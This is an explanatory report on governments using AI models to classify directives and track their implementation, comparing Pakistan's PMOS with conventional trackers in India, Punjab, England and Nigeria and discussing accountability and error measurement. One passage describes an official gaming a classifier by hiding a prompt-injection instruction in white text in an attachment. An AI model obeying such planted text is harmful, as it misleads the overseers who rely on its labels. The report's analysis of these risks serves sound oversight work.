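# Government use of AI to classify official directives and monitor their implementation: oversight, auditability and opaque administrative judgement

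## How governments track their own orders, and what an AI classifier adds

A directive is an instruction from a head of government, a minister or a cabinet that a public body must carry out. Prime ministers and cabinets issue directives in letters, minutes and meetings, and depend on ministries to carry them out. Implementation monitoring means recording and checking whether the ministries have done so. The centre of government, meaning the offices that directly serve the cabinet and the prime minister or president, usually does this monitoring.

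Governments ordinarily use a conventional tracker, a register or dashboard in which people enter each directive's category, owner, deadline and status, and fixed rules raise alerts when a deadline passes. Some governments have begun to add a classification layer, in which an AI model reads the directive and assigns such labels. In July 2026, Pakistan's prime minister launched a platform with this layer, according to Geo News' *PM Office adopts AI-based system to monitor, implement Premier Shehbaz's directives* (2026). The labels are normally decision support, meaning that they inform an official who formally makes the decision. They still affect which reminders and lateness warnings are sent and what the prime minister sees in the summary.

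### Why the centre keeps track

The people who give government orders work apart from the people who carry them out, and have different concerns. *Steering government through complexity*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, treats the centre of government as the bridge "between political direction and administrative execution". The OECD's *Monitoring and enhancing performance* reports that 19 of the 26 centres surveyed in 2023 called monitoring the performance of the whole government their top priority or a significant one. A centre that knows what has stalled can remove an obstacle, change a programme or move money. It also makes demands on ministries, and the OECD warns of tension between them unless their roles are clear.

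Monitoring is narrower than evaluation. It follows progress on a commitment, while evaluation assesses whether the policy was well designed and what effects it had. A tracker will show a success if a ministry carries out a directive exactly as written, even if doing so does no good.

India's experience suggests that tracking government orders takes repeated follow-up. In 2016 the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that serves the Indian cabinet, told departments that their online reports had to give "specific implementation status on each point" of a cabinet decision, according to Millennium Post's *Depts to put action taken on Cabinet decisions online* (2016). Some departments may have been sending only general accounts of their activity. In 2019 the Cabinet Secretary wrote to the head of every ministry, for the second time in nearly a month, asking them to pursue each decision until they had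 implemented it, according to Archis Mohan's *Govt depts again asked to implement Cabinet panel decisions within deadline*.

### One directive from issue to closure

Those Indian departments report on a portal called eSamikSha. It is a useful example because the Indian Cabinet Secretariat's undated brochure, *About eSamikSha*, describes the whole workflow, no part of which uses AI.

Here, a directive starts as a decision at a meeting. An official registers it by entering a description of the meeting and breaking the decisions into "action points", then assigns each point to one or more agencies. The software generates a unique number and sends a text message and an email to everyone responsible. A monitoring official can set a target date, but the agency reports its own progress. When the portal launched, NIC (2014), the government's National Informatics Centre, told ministries to update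 each decision whenever its status changed and at least once a month. The four possible statuses are not started, under implementation, implemented, and no further action required. Reminders go out at regular intervals and on the target date, and senior officials can give directions at any stage. For large projects and schemes, ministries settle routine issues and the hard ones go up to PRAGATI, the prime minister's own review, according to India's Press Information Bureau.

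If three agencies share an action point, it stays open until all three have marked it as implemented or as needing no further action. Officials can then move finished categories to an archive.

Reports should be verified before an order is closed, but this step is weak. Monitoring officials can change an order's status, but the brochure does not say how to test the evidence that it has been "implemented". Usually, the agency that did the work also declares it done. In Greece, by contrast, ministries have no direct access to the central tracker, MAZI, according to the OECD's *Greece*, a chapter on how the government monitors its reforms. Central officials write weekly and monthly reports on each ministry and raise any slippage with it. This lets the centre review each claim but takes staff time, and the government is now preparing a version that ministries can update themselves.

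Governments could use a language model at each of these steps. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to written instructions, called the prompt.

| Step | What officials do in a conventional tracker | What a language model could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue | Write the minutes or the letter | Draft the wording from notes |
| Registration | Split the text into action points, pick a category | Propose the points and the category |
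| Assignment | Name the responsible body and the date | Propose both, from the wording and from past orders |
| Reporting | Type a status and a note | Turn a ministry's long report into a status |
| Verification | Compare the report with evidence, if anyone does | Compare attached documents with a test of completion |
| Closure | Close the file | Recommend closure, or reopening if the problem returns |

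In Greece, using AI to track government orders is still mostly a proposal. The OECD suggests that AI could pass updates from ministries to the centre of government and answer specific questions from decision-makers. The closest tool now being built is a risk score, which will use past delays on a project and on similar ones to calculate how likely the project is to go off track.

### Extraction, inference and the judgement of completion

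A conventional tracker sends alerts according to rules that anyone can read, such as sending a message if the date has passed and the status is still "under implementation". An official who doubts an alert can look up the rule. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* describes such if-then programs as the older sort of AI, and adds that some people would not call them AI. Language models are neural networks that learn from examples, and the OECD notes that their complexity can make it difficult to understand how they produce a given output. An official who doubts a model's label can examine the directive and the prompt, but these may not explain it.

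The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers" all of its outputs from its inputs. A finer distinction is useful for directives, because a classification layer does three jobs that differ in what could prove their results wrong.

Extraction means copying out something in the text, such as the names of the ministries, a date or a sum of money. A checker needs only the text to verify the result. If the deadline in the order is 30 June and the field holds 30 July, the field is clearly wrong.

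Inference, in the narrow sense, means filling a field that the text leaves empty. For example, an order may name no lead ministry although the form has a box for one. The model then supplies a plausible name, perhaps because similar orders went to that ministry before. A checker who has the text can judge whether the answer is reasonable, but only the person who gave the order could confirm that it is correct. A more capable model does not solve this problem, because the missing information is not in the text.

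Judging whether a directive has been completed requires evidence from outside the directive, such as payment records, a published regulation or an inspector's photographs, and a standard for what counts as done. The model can misread the evidence, or read it correctly but apply a standard that nobody chose.

A date that the model copied from the text looks the same in the database as one it made up, unless the designers record where each value came from or let the model return "not stated".

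### An order about export refunds

In an invented case, a prime minister meets with exporters and then orders the ministries of finance, commerce and digital affairs to "resolve delays in export refunds as soon as possible". An export refund is tax that a firm paid on its materials and can reclaim once it has exported the goods. In this country, finance pays the refunds, commerce certifies that the goods qualify, and digital affairs runs the portal where firms file claims.

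From the refund order, the model extracts three ministries, a topic and the phrase "as soon as possible". Even the topic can be classified in more than one way. The OECD suggests that Greece could sort its projects by COFOG, a standard international list of government functions. COFOG puts commercial affairs under "economic affairs", and financial and fiscal affairs under "general public services". The refund order could go under either heading, and a trade adviser who searches only one will miss whatever the model filed under the other.

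The model's choice of lead ministry also affects how a delay is understood and who has to account for it. If the model enters finance, the delay is treated as a cash problem and the finance secretary gets the reminders. If it enters commerce, the delay is treated as a paperwork problem. When finance is the lead but the real cause is a fault in the portal, finance has to explain the delay every month, while digital affairs may not have to explain anything. In Greece, the OECD found that scattered responsibilities had made it hard to designate the right lead ministry, and that unclear ownership had led to friction and delay. India's closure rule avoids part of the problem by holding all three agencies to the same point, but it leaves nobody in charge.

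The model has to turn "as soon as possible" into a date before the system can send an alert. A thirty-day deadline would push finance to pay the easy claims quickly. A six-month deadline would leave time to repair the portal, but small exporters would run short of money while they waited. If the model picks a bad date, a named civil servant bears the consequences. In the Pakistani system, for example, overdue tasks appear as pop-up notices on the accounts of federal secretaries, according to ARY News' *Pakistan plans to transform monitoring system through digital oversight* (2026).

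Urgency is hard to judge from wording alone if a prime minister's office writes "as soon as possible" in nearly every letter. The phrase then barely distinguishes urgent directives from others, and a model that takes it at face value will mark nearly everything urgent. Officials have limited hours, so directives with duller wording slip down the list, and the people waiting on them lose out.

An error in the test of completion does the most damage. Suppose 1,000 exporters' claims are overdue, and the finance ministry pays the 900 smallest and reports the delays resolved. The remaining 100 claims hold 60% of the money, so the ministry has done 90% of the job by number of claims but only 40% by value. The prime minister may instead have wanted new claims to be processed on time, in which case clearing the backlog would not carry out the order. If the model marks the order complete based on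 the number of claims paid and an official closes the file, the reminders stop. The exporters still waiting for the larger sums have probably never seen the record and have no way to object to it.

A clerk using a conventional tracker has to fill in the same boxes and also guesses, often without recording why, which limits how far the model can be criticised for guessing. But the clerk can telephone the prime minister's office to ask what an order meant, and is likely to do so when a minister will be angry about the answer. The model fills in every box in seconds, for every order that month, so unless someone has built a pause into the process, nobody may notice that an order was unclear.

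### Who answers for a wrong label

The OECD lists real-time monitoring among the ways AI could make government more accountable. Whether it does depends on the definition of accountability. In his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defined it narrowly enough to test, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face good or bad consequences.

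Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from a third party, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister. Openness alone is not enough, because it does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise anything. A live dashboard of directives therefore provides at most the informing part of accountability.

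When the labels are right, the finance ministry is clearly the actor in the refund case and the prime minister's office is its forum. But if the model entered a deadline of 30 days when the prime minister had three months in mind, the finance secretary must explain on day 31 why the ministry missed a date that no person with authority chose. The prime minister's office is the actor responsible for that date, and its forum has to be someone who can question the office and impose consequences. The finance ministry can complain, but it sits lower in the hierarchy and has little to threaten with. Of the forums that Bovens lists, parliament, the courts and the auditors look more promising. He also lists interest groups, which here would mean the exporters, but doubts that they are full forums yet because they often lack the power to judge or punish.

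Any of these forums would face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that an outsider cannot tell who did what. A wrong deadline might come from the firm that built the model, the official who wrote "if no date is given, assume 30 days" into the prompt, the designer who made the date box compulsory, or the clerk who clicked "accept" on 60 labels that morning. The official who wrote the prompt may have changed jobs since. Bovens observes that people in public bodies often leave before their rules take effect or before anyone finds out how badly the rules worked.

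Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign accountability. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, so it need not find a culprit. It can hold the leader to account, so the head of the prime minister's office answers for a label that he or she never saw. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks suits only special cases such as small cabinets. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution. He considers the last the fairest, but it is also the most demanding in the refund case, because it requires a record of the directive as the model received it, the model version, the prompt, and the name of whoever accepted the result. A system is auditable if an outsider can establish those facts and test whether the result was right. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later book chapter, quotes a description of accountability by Olsen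 (2015) that begins with establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility, which may be the hardest steps when a machine produced the label.

The model cannot take the place of any of these people, because actors in Bovens's scheme are individuals or organisations and a program cannot face consequences. "The AI got it wrong" may describe the fault correctly, but it gives the forum nobody to question.

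### Counting the errors

Suppose that in one quarter ministries report 40 directives as complete, including the refund order. Based on these reports, the model classifies 32 as complete. Two experienced officials then check all 40 files by hand, using a written test for each directive, and find that 30 are complete.

| | Finished | Not finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model marked it complete | 27 | 5 |
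| Model left it open | 3 | 5 |

The five unfinished directives that the model marked complete are false positives, and the three finished ones it left open are false negatives. Precision is the share of items given a label that were labelled correctly, in this case 27 of 32, or 84%. Recall is the share of items that should have the label that received it, in this case 27 of 30, or 90%. Neither figure is enough on its own. A model that marked all 40 directives complete would have perfect recall but only 75% precision. A model that marked only the most obvious case complete would probably have 100% precision but about 3% recall.

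The two kinds of error also affect different people. For the label "complete", a false negative sends a ministry an undeserved reminder and makes it resubmit its evidence, while a false positive lets an unfinished job go unnoticed. Precision therefore matters more than recall for this label. Recall probably matters more for "urgent", since a false alarm wastes an afternoon but a false negative can leave a real emergency in the queue.

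Complaints will give the office a misleading picture of the classifier's errors. The ministries behind the three false negatives will complain, but those behind the five false positives have no reason to. The office will miss those five, which matter more, unless it checks a sample of closed files.

These percentages also depend on the written tests. The refund order is one of the five false positives because the two officials measured the share of the money paid, and 40% was too little to count the delay as resolved. If their test had required ministries to pay 90% of claims by number, the same label would have been correct, and precision would have risen to 28 of 32 with no change to the model. The fields that the model inferred have no written test at first. To check the lead ministry, an auditor can ask several people to name it without seeing the model's answer, and measure how often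 they agree with the model and with each other. But the model's deadline for the refund order cannot be marked right or wrong until someone in the prime minister's office writes down what "as soon as possible" was supposed to mean.

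## Conventional tracking systems: red flags, targets and delivery units

A government that distrusts an AI classifier would normally use a conventional tracker instead, so the fair test of the classifier is whether it works better than the tracker. Conventional trackers sometimes change what officials do, but they also use arbitrary rules and contain false entries, and researchers have measured some of the damage.

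### The red flag in Punjab

Some of the best evidence comes from rural health clinics in Punjab, a Pakistani province of about 100 million people. The tracker there monitored whether staff turned up for work, which is a standing duty rather than a one-off order from a prime minister. But the steps are much the same as for a directive. Someone reports from the field, a fixed rule triggers an alert, and a senior official decides whether to act.

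Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020), in *Data and Policy Decisions*, tested the system with the province's Department of Health. Inspectors there are supposed to visit every clinic in their area once a month. They used to fill in paper forms, which clerks typed into a spreadsheet for a monthly report. This rarely worked, and before the experiment inspectors had visited fewer than a quarter of the clinics in the previous month. Inspectors in 18 of 35 districts, chosen at random, got a smartphone app, while the other 17 districts kept the paper forms.

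The app recorded the same things as the form, including patient visits, stocks of medicine and which staff were absent. It also stamped each report with the time and place, and inspectors had to photograph themselves with everyone they marked as present. The reports went straight to an online dashboard for each district's senior health official and for the provincial health secretary.

The researchers sent their own surveyors to 850 clinics without warning. In June 2012, inspectors had visited 51.9% of clinics in the smartphone districts within the past month, against 25.5% in the paper districts. By October the figures were 33.8% and 23.5%, a gap that could be due to chance. The extra inspections did not clearly bring more staff to work. Doctors' attendance rose in some of the researchers' calculations but not in others. It happened to be 17 percentage points higher in the smartphone districts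 at the start, so the results are sensitive to how one corrects for that difference.

The second part of the experiment tested whether senior officials acted on what the dashboard showed them. A clinic generally has seven staff. If an inspector reported three or more of them absent, the dashboard highlighted the report in red. Only the researchers knew the exact rule. They chose three because most reports had two or three absences, so this threshold gave them the largest groups to compare. It did not reflect a judgement about how many absences a clinic could manage with. The rule also counted all staff equally, so it flagged a clinic missing three junior staff but not one missing only its doctor and midwife.

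The researchers compared clinics with exactly three absences to clinics with exactly two, because the red clinics as a group were worse staffed than the others to begin with. If clinics just on either side of the cut-off are otherwise alike, any later difference between them comes from the flag. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. The main calculation used surveyors' visits 11 to 25 days after the inspection. Officials looked at the dashboard about once a week, so this delay gave them time to complain and the doctor time to react.

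Surveyors found a doctor at 41.3% of flagged clinics and 23.6% of unflagged ones, a difference of 17.7 percentage points, or a 75% increase. Attendance among other staff did not change. Both kinds of report were on the same dashboard and the clinics were only one absence apart, so the red highlighting seems to have caused the difference in doctor attendance.

This result rests on 130 reports and has a standard error of 8.2 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 34 points. The researchers also had a lot of freedom in choosing how many days after a flag to count. They found a positive effect across a wide range of the 750 windows they tried, but it was no longer statistically significant when they included clinics further from the cut-off. A clinic might also recover from an unusually bad day without any help, but the researchers found no sign of this when they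 repeated the comparison at false cut-offs (one absence against two, and three against four), where the colour does not change. They could not rule out that officials made time for the red clinics by neglecting the others, in which case part of the gap would come from the other clinics getting worse.

Callen and colleagues did not observe what the officials did, but their government partners thought the officials had most likely reprimanded the doctors verbally. That only works if officials are free to reprimand doctors. In the third of constituencies with the most competitive elections, a flag raised doctors' attendance by 35.9 points, while in the least competitive third it had no apparent effect. The researchers call this finding speculative, but 44% of the senior health officials told them that a politician had interfered in the past year when they tried to punish an employee. One inspector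 told the researcher Ali Hasanain that the phone was useless, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. He already knew who was absent but could not reprimand people who had political protection, so a more accurate label would not have helped him.

The whole system cost $17,800 to set up and $510 a month to run, and Punjab later extended it to the entire province. Anyone proposing to add AI to a tracker should have to show what it would achieve beyond what a system at that price can do by marking rows in red.

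### English targets and the eight-minute spike

Unlike Punjab's inspectors, who reported on other people and had to supply photographs, English hospitals and ambulance services reported on themselves, and their managers could lose their jobs over the figures. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each National Health Service organisation a published yearly star rating, based on about 50 kinds of target. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this approach "targets and terror".

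Reported performance improved sharply. One target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance services managed only 40%. In 2002–03 it became a key part of the star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%. Waiting lists for planned hospital treatment also shrank. By March 2003, English hospitals reported almost no patients who had waited more than a year. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

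Some of this progress was false. A chart of ambulance response times should show a fairly smooth curve, with somewhat fewer calls at each later minute, but some services' records had a spike at eight minutes. This strongly suggests that staff had rewritten times between eight and nine minutes as less than eight. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate, found evidence of such "corrected" times in a third of ambulance services.

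Staff could also improve the figures without changing any recorded times. Some services logged under 10% of emergency calls as Category A while others logged over 50%, and it was unclear when the clock should start. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* adds that the first vehicle to arrive met the target, even if it was a motorbike and the patient still had to wait for an ambulance to hospital.

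Targets also drew effort away from work they did not cover. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards it. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher.

Nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients reported this in a survey. Bevan and Hood call the missing checks an "audit hole" and mention a cynical explanation, that the centre of government wanted good figures as much as the hospitals did. A prime minister's office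 that reports how many of its own directives ministries have completed faces the same temptation to leave the figures unchecked.

Targets may still be useful despite gaming on this scale. LSE, where Bevan worked, summarises his research as showing that targets with sanctions can work if they measure something important that is hard to manipulate, such as ambulance response times. Response times do not seem that hard to manipulate, given that a third of services had probably altered theirs. But recording nine-minute calls as eight minutes cannot on its own explain a rise from 40% to nearly 70%.

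### Monitoring and unfinished projects in Nigeria

In Nigeria's civil service, organisations that gave their officials more autonomy completed more of their public projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed less. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, combined a survey of management in these organisations with independent engineers' assessments of how much of 4,700 projects had been built or delivered, so they did not have to trust the ministries' own reports.

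A World Bank blog post on the research reports that project completion was 14% higher with one standard deviation more autonomy, and 12% lower with one standard deviation more performance-based management. A standard deviation measures how much organisations typically differ from the average. Performance-based management here means collecting indicators on projects, reviewing them, and rewarding officials for results. The figures may come from a draft that predates the published article, so they are best read as rough. The post also reports that ministries never started 38% of the projects and fully completed only 31%.

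This was not an experiment, and the causation could be reversed, because an organisation whose projects are already failing may attract more monitoring. But monitoring could plausibly do harm. Officials who spend time on reports have less time for the project, and someone who will be judged by an indicator may stick to a plan that no longer makes sense.

The Nigerian and Punjabi results are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. An inspector can easily see whether a doctor is at the clinic, and a reprimanded doctor knows what to do, whereas a construction project may need changes that no indicator covers. A directive to "publish the new fee schedule by Friday" is like attendance, and a red flag might well get it done. A directive to "resolve delays in export refunds" is more like construction, because officials must find out what is causing the delays. Pressure to show good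 numbers could lead them to pay the smallest claims first.

### Delivery units and a chief minister's dashboard

A delivery unit is a team at the centre of government that limits the burden of monitoring by following only a short list of the leader's priorities. Tony Blair's government set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit in Britain in 2001. Bevan and Hood describe its "war room" approach to a set of key targets, of which only two or three concerned health. The Treasury attached ten or so health targets to the money it gave the Department of Health, and the department had its 50 kinds of target for the star ratings. With two or three targets, the prime minister's staff can learn the details of each one and argue about them with the ministry. They have little need for software to sort the targets, but someone has to decide what to leave off the list.

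The Indian state of Himachal Pradesh has a Chief Minister Dashboard for tracking government projects and schemes, and officials are still deciding what to put on it. When Chief Minister Sukhvinder Singh Sukhu reviewed the platform around mid-2026, they were finalising the horticulture department's programmes, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. He told the other departments to identify their flagship programmes for real-time monitoring. This gives departments some choice over what the chief minister sees, and they have little reason to nominate a scheme that is going badly.

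### Point by point against an AI classifier

A classification layer would change how a tracker produces its labels, and therefore how people can check and manipulate them.

| | Conventional tracker | AI classification layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who assigns the label? | A clerk, an inspector or the ministry itself, with a fixed rule for alerts | The model, usually with an official who can accept or change it |
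| Can anyone read the rule? | Yes, if the office discloses it | People can read the prompt, but cannot predict every label from it |
| Does the same input give the same result? | The rule always does, but people differ | Often, though random variation or a new model version can change it |
| Who can explain an error? | Whoever made the entry or set the rule | Whoever accepted the label, wrote the prompt or supplied the model, and each may know only part of the answer |
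| How can a ministry game it? | Alter an entry, change its category, or neglect what nobody counts | Word its report so that the model gives the label it wants |

The people who enter data in a conventional tracker often have an interest in the result. Ambulance staff decided which calls were Category A, and their managers' jobs depended partly on those calls. Using a model to assign labels removes the personal incentive to alter a record, such as a nine-minute response time, to protect a manager. But this advantage disappears if the model's only evidence comes from the ministry being monitored. If the model labels work on refund delays "complete" based only on the finance ministry's report that it has resolved them, the label just repeats the ministry's claim.

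Punjab's officials could not look up the rule behind the red flags, so a conventional tracker can be as opaque to its users as a language model. But the researchers could disclose the rule in one sentence. Anyone who reads that sentence can see that the number three is arbitrary, and can argue for a different number or for counting the doctor separately. A prompt might tell a model to mark an order as urgent "if it needs prompt action". An official can object that this is vague, but someone has to run the model on many orders to find out which ones it will mark.

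A public rule is also easier to game, because managers know exactly which number to hit. Bevan and Hood therefore suggest keeping some details secret until after the assessment. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are on or what speed triggers them. An AI model's opacity might also make gaming harder, but an office that uses a language model may be unable to explain a label even afterwards. The police, by contrast, know what speed triggers the camera and can prove it later in court.

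**A fixed rule gives the same result for the same input.** Three absences turned a report red every time. If the rule is wrong, the software repeats the mistake in every case, as happened with Australian compliance software that left out a legal discretion. A fixed rule also doesn't ensure that its inputs are consistent. Before any rule applied, ambulance services differed widely in the share of calls they put in Category A, and it is hard to believe that the emergencies themselves varied that much. A single model that sorted every service's calls might have treated patients more equally.

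Language models commonly generate text partly at random, so two runs on the refund order could produce different deadlines. Offices can reduce this randomness by changing a setting. A supplier may also replace the model, and old orders could then get new labels although nobody has edited them. An office can check for both problems with little effort by running the same few dozen directives through the system twice, and again after every update.

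In a conventional tracking system, someone can usually explain an error. If a Punjabi doctor disputes an absence, the senior official can call the inspector, and the time and location stamps show whether the inspector was at the clinic. Other conventional records are harder to trace. The National Audit Office, which audits central government spending in Britain, found that nine health trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some cases involved junior staff who followed an incorrect procedure, and others looked like deliberate manipulation. Five of the nine came to light only after pressure from outsiders, but each adjustment was made by a person who could say why.

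If an official asks a language model why it marked the refund order complete, the model will write a fluent explanation after the fact, which may not describe what led to the label. The person who accepted the label can give a better account if they read the file. If they didn't, nobody can say why the file was closed. This would matter a good deal in a system like Pakistan's, where the resulting alerts go to the most senior civil servants.

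In a conventional tracker, a ministry that wants to look good has to enter something false or redefine what counts. If a language model classifies the reports, careful wording may be enough. The finance ministry could replace "we have paid 900 of 1,000 claims" with "the great majority of exporters have now received their refunds", which is also true but hides the fact that 60% of the money is still unpaid. The ministry could even test several drafts on a commercial language model and submit the one that makes the work sound most complete. A dishonest official could go further and hide an instruction to the model in an attachment, for example in white text on a white page. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

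Altered ambulance times left a spike that was visible on a chart. Favourable wording leaves no such trace, but neither does a false status in a conventional tracker. On India's eSamikSha portal, for instance, a false "implemented" looks the same as a true one. In both kinds of system, someone has to compare the report with evidence that the ministry does not control. Punjab's surveyors did this by visiting clinics unannounced, and Nigeria's engineers by assessing the projects themselves. For the refund order, an official could telephone twenty exporters, chosen at random from the list of overdue claims, and ask whether they have received their money.

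## Pakistan, Mongolia and Albania: AI that reads official orders and laws

Pakistan's Prime Minister's Office System (PMOS), which Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif launched on 21 July 2026, combines a directive tracker with an AI model that reads and sorts the directives. The government has described the purpose of PMOS at length but has said very little about how the model works or how often it is right. Mongolia's anti-corruption authority and Albania's information agency also use AI to read official texts, but mostly to compare them with the law, so a lawyer with both documents can check much of the result.

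### What PMOS does

The Pakistan Digital Authority (PDA), the state agency that built PMOS, demonstrated it to ministers on 17 June 2026. The Prime Minister's Office uses the platform to send directives to federal ministries and track their progress, and overdue tasks trigger pop-up alerts to federal secretaries. Officials also described a research assistant that draws on earlier directives, decisions and official orders. The Press Information Department's *PMOS to Transform Government Monitoring Through Real-Time Digital Oversight* (2026) calls this assistant "sovereign" and "GPT-powered". It adds that the assistant will be able to complete official tasks for civil servants, but gives no examples.

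At the launch five weeks later, officials described a repository that holds every directive from the prime minister and its full implementation history. They called it a permanent record of government decision-making, according to *PM launches AI-powered PM Office System to digitally track, monitor directives*, a report by Pakistan's state news agency, the Associated Press of Pakistan. An AI layer reads, classifies and analyses the directives. PMOS follows each one through "verified completion" and keeps monitoring it afterwards. This continued monitoring could be valuable because a problem may return after an official closes the file. For example, ministries might clear a backlog of export refunds and then let a new one build up.

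The other launch reports add little because they repeat the same briefing. The Express Tribune's *PM launches AI-powered system to digitise governance, track official directives* (2026) attributes its account to the Prime Minister's Office and that office's post on X. None of these reports describes an independent test.

It is also unclear how much of PMOS depends on AI. A pop-up about an overdue task needs only a date and a fixed rule, and the June release does not mention classification. The government has not said which labels the AI layer assigns, or whether they include the deadline and the lead ministry. PMOS may be a mostly conventional tracker with a chatbot, or its labels may determine which tasks secretaries have to answer for. The launch briefing could support either reading. It described the AI as a central component of decision-making, but also described PMOS as a decision-support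 platform, which would leave the decisions to officials.

Pakistan had already tried simpler alerts. In 2019 the office of Imran Khan, then prime minister, gave ministries 30 days for a set of administrative tasks, such as listing their vacant posts. One ministry received a yellow letter when half the time had passed and a red letter once it was late, Dawn reported. The office sent red letters to 27 of 34 ministries and said the letters would count in performance reports. The rule was easy to understand, but with about four in five ministries marked red, a prime minister could not tell from the letters which ministry most needed attention. A model that rated each task's difficulty or importance might do better, if its ratings were sound.

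Ahad Cheema, the minister for economic affairs, says PMOS replaces a manual system that needed repeated letters. Aaj News' *وزیراعظم آفس کے لیے نیا ’پی ایم او سسٹم‘*, an Urdu report on the launch, reports him saying that the new system corrects several technical flaws in the old one, but he did not list them there. The government has not published figures on how many directives stalled under the old system, so outsiders have no baseline for judging the new one.

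### A week to upload the data

On 25 July, four days after the launch, Cheema told all federal secretaries to upload the bulk of their ministries' data by the following week and to check their tasks on PMOS at least twice a day, according to the Press Information Department's *PM Office Intensifies Operationalization of PMOS* (2026). The release does not define "ministry data", which could mean a list of open directives or something much larger. A week is a short time for either if the records are old or incomplete. An official who has to upload hundreds of files in that time will probably not check how the model has labelled them.

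Cheema wanted ministries to carry out routine assignments without delay. For complex ones, he asked them to record what was holding up the work and propose a realistic timeline. The minister, the relevant secretary and staff from the Prime Minister's Office would then meet to agree on dates.

These meetings give ministries a way to contest a bad deadline. In the invented refund case, the finance secretary could explain that the claims portal needs three months of repairs and ask for more time. But the secretary would be appealing to the same office that issued the directive. Someone also has to sort routine assignments from complex ones. If the AI layer does this, it could mark a complex task as routine, and the ministry would be late before anyone discussed the problem.

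The secretaries promised to stay fully engaged with the platform for "the coming one to two weeks". India's repeated reminders to its ministries suggest that officials' attention in the first two weeks does not reliably predict how much they will use a platform in its second year.

In late August the Prime Minister's Office wrote to about 41 secretaries and heads of departments, complaining that one ministry had completed its tasks "in terms of process only", without regard to their purpose. An official told the journalist Shahbaz Rana that the letter arose from a controversy over betel nut imports. The food ministry had approved draft import rules in September 2025, but the notification issued on 17 October reportedly differed from the draft in important ways (Rana, 2026, *Shehbaz warns ministries over lax governance*).

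The notification predates PMOS by nine months, so it is not evidence that PMOS failed, but it does show a mistake that a tracker can easily make. If the test of completion is whether the ministry has issued a notification, the tracker would close the file even if the published text differs from the approved draft. A language model could help by comparing the two texts and listing the differences, which an official could check in a few minutes. The model would need the approved draft, and it could not tell from the texts alone whether someone had authorised the changes.

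After the launch, the Prime Minister's Office also began requiring ministries to submit digital records as evidence of their performance since February 2024, according to *PM Office Makes Digital Evidence Mandatory for Ministry Performance Reports* by PhoneWorld, a technology news site. The records must cover reforms, public services, development projects and spending, and the office will reject claims that lack supporting documents. PhoneWorld does not report whether ministries will submit the records through PMOS or who will assess them.

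This is better than accepting a ministry's word, but the ministry still chooses the documents. In the refund case, the finance ministry could attach 900 genuine payment receipts and leave out the unpaid claims. Two and a half years of records from every ministry would also be a lot to read, which makes it tempting to have a model read them.

### What the government has not disclosed

The two official releases and the launch reports leave out most of what an outsider would need to audit PMOS.

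| Question | What the government has said |
| --- | --- |
| Which model reads the directives? | It has not named one. It calls the research assistant "GPT-powered" but gives no version or supplier |
| How often is the model wrong? | It has given no error rate and described no accuracy test |
| Can an official override a label? | It has described no procedure, though secretaries can discuss timelines in review meetings |
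| Does anyone outside the government audit the system? | It has mentioned no audit. Completion is "verified", but it has not said by whom |
| How long does PMOS keep data? | It calls the record permanent, with no published rule on deleting or correcting entries |
| Can parliament or the auditor general inspect it? | It has mentioned no access for either |

The safeguards may exist despite these gaps. The PDA may have tested the model thoroughly, and an internal manual may explain how to change a label. But exporters, journalists and members of parliament have never seen such a manual, so they cannot rely on it.

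The government's few statements about the model are ambiguous. GPT is OpenAI's name for its models, but people also use it loosely for any similar chatbot. "Sovereign" usually means that a country controls the system and keeps the data within its borders. The PDA might be running a freely available model on its own servers, or it might have a contract with a foreign supplier that includes some guarantees. Such a contract could leave the prime minister's unpublished orders more exposed.

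The error rate for completed directives may be the easiest of the missing facts to supply. Two officials could reread 40 closed files against written tests, as in the earlier example, and publish the precision without revealing what any directive said. The government plans to extend PMOS from the Prime Minister's Office to the wider federal administration, and it would make sense to do this check first, since other offices will otherwise inherit any errors the system makes.

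### How an early mistake could become a precedent

The research assistant draws on past directives. If the repository stores the model's labels beside the text, the assistant may draw on those too, and a wrong label could then influence later decisions. This is a risk of the design as officials have described it, but no report shows that it has happened, and the government has not said whether the assistant has access to the labels.

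Suppose a system like this one wrongly records commerce as the lead ministry for the refund order, when the delay comes from the portal that digital affairs runs. A year later the prime minister issues a similar order about customs refunds. An official asks the assistant which ministry should lead, and it finds the earlier order and suggests commerce. The official accepts, which is reasonable given what the screen shows. The repository now holds two orders that name commerce as the lead, the second with a human approval. The next official who asks will get an answer that looks better supported, even though nobody has checked which ministry should lead.

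The same thing can happen without an assistant if developers train the classifier on its own past labels or put those labels into the prompt as examples.

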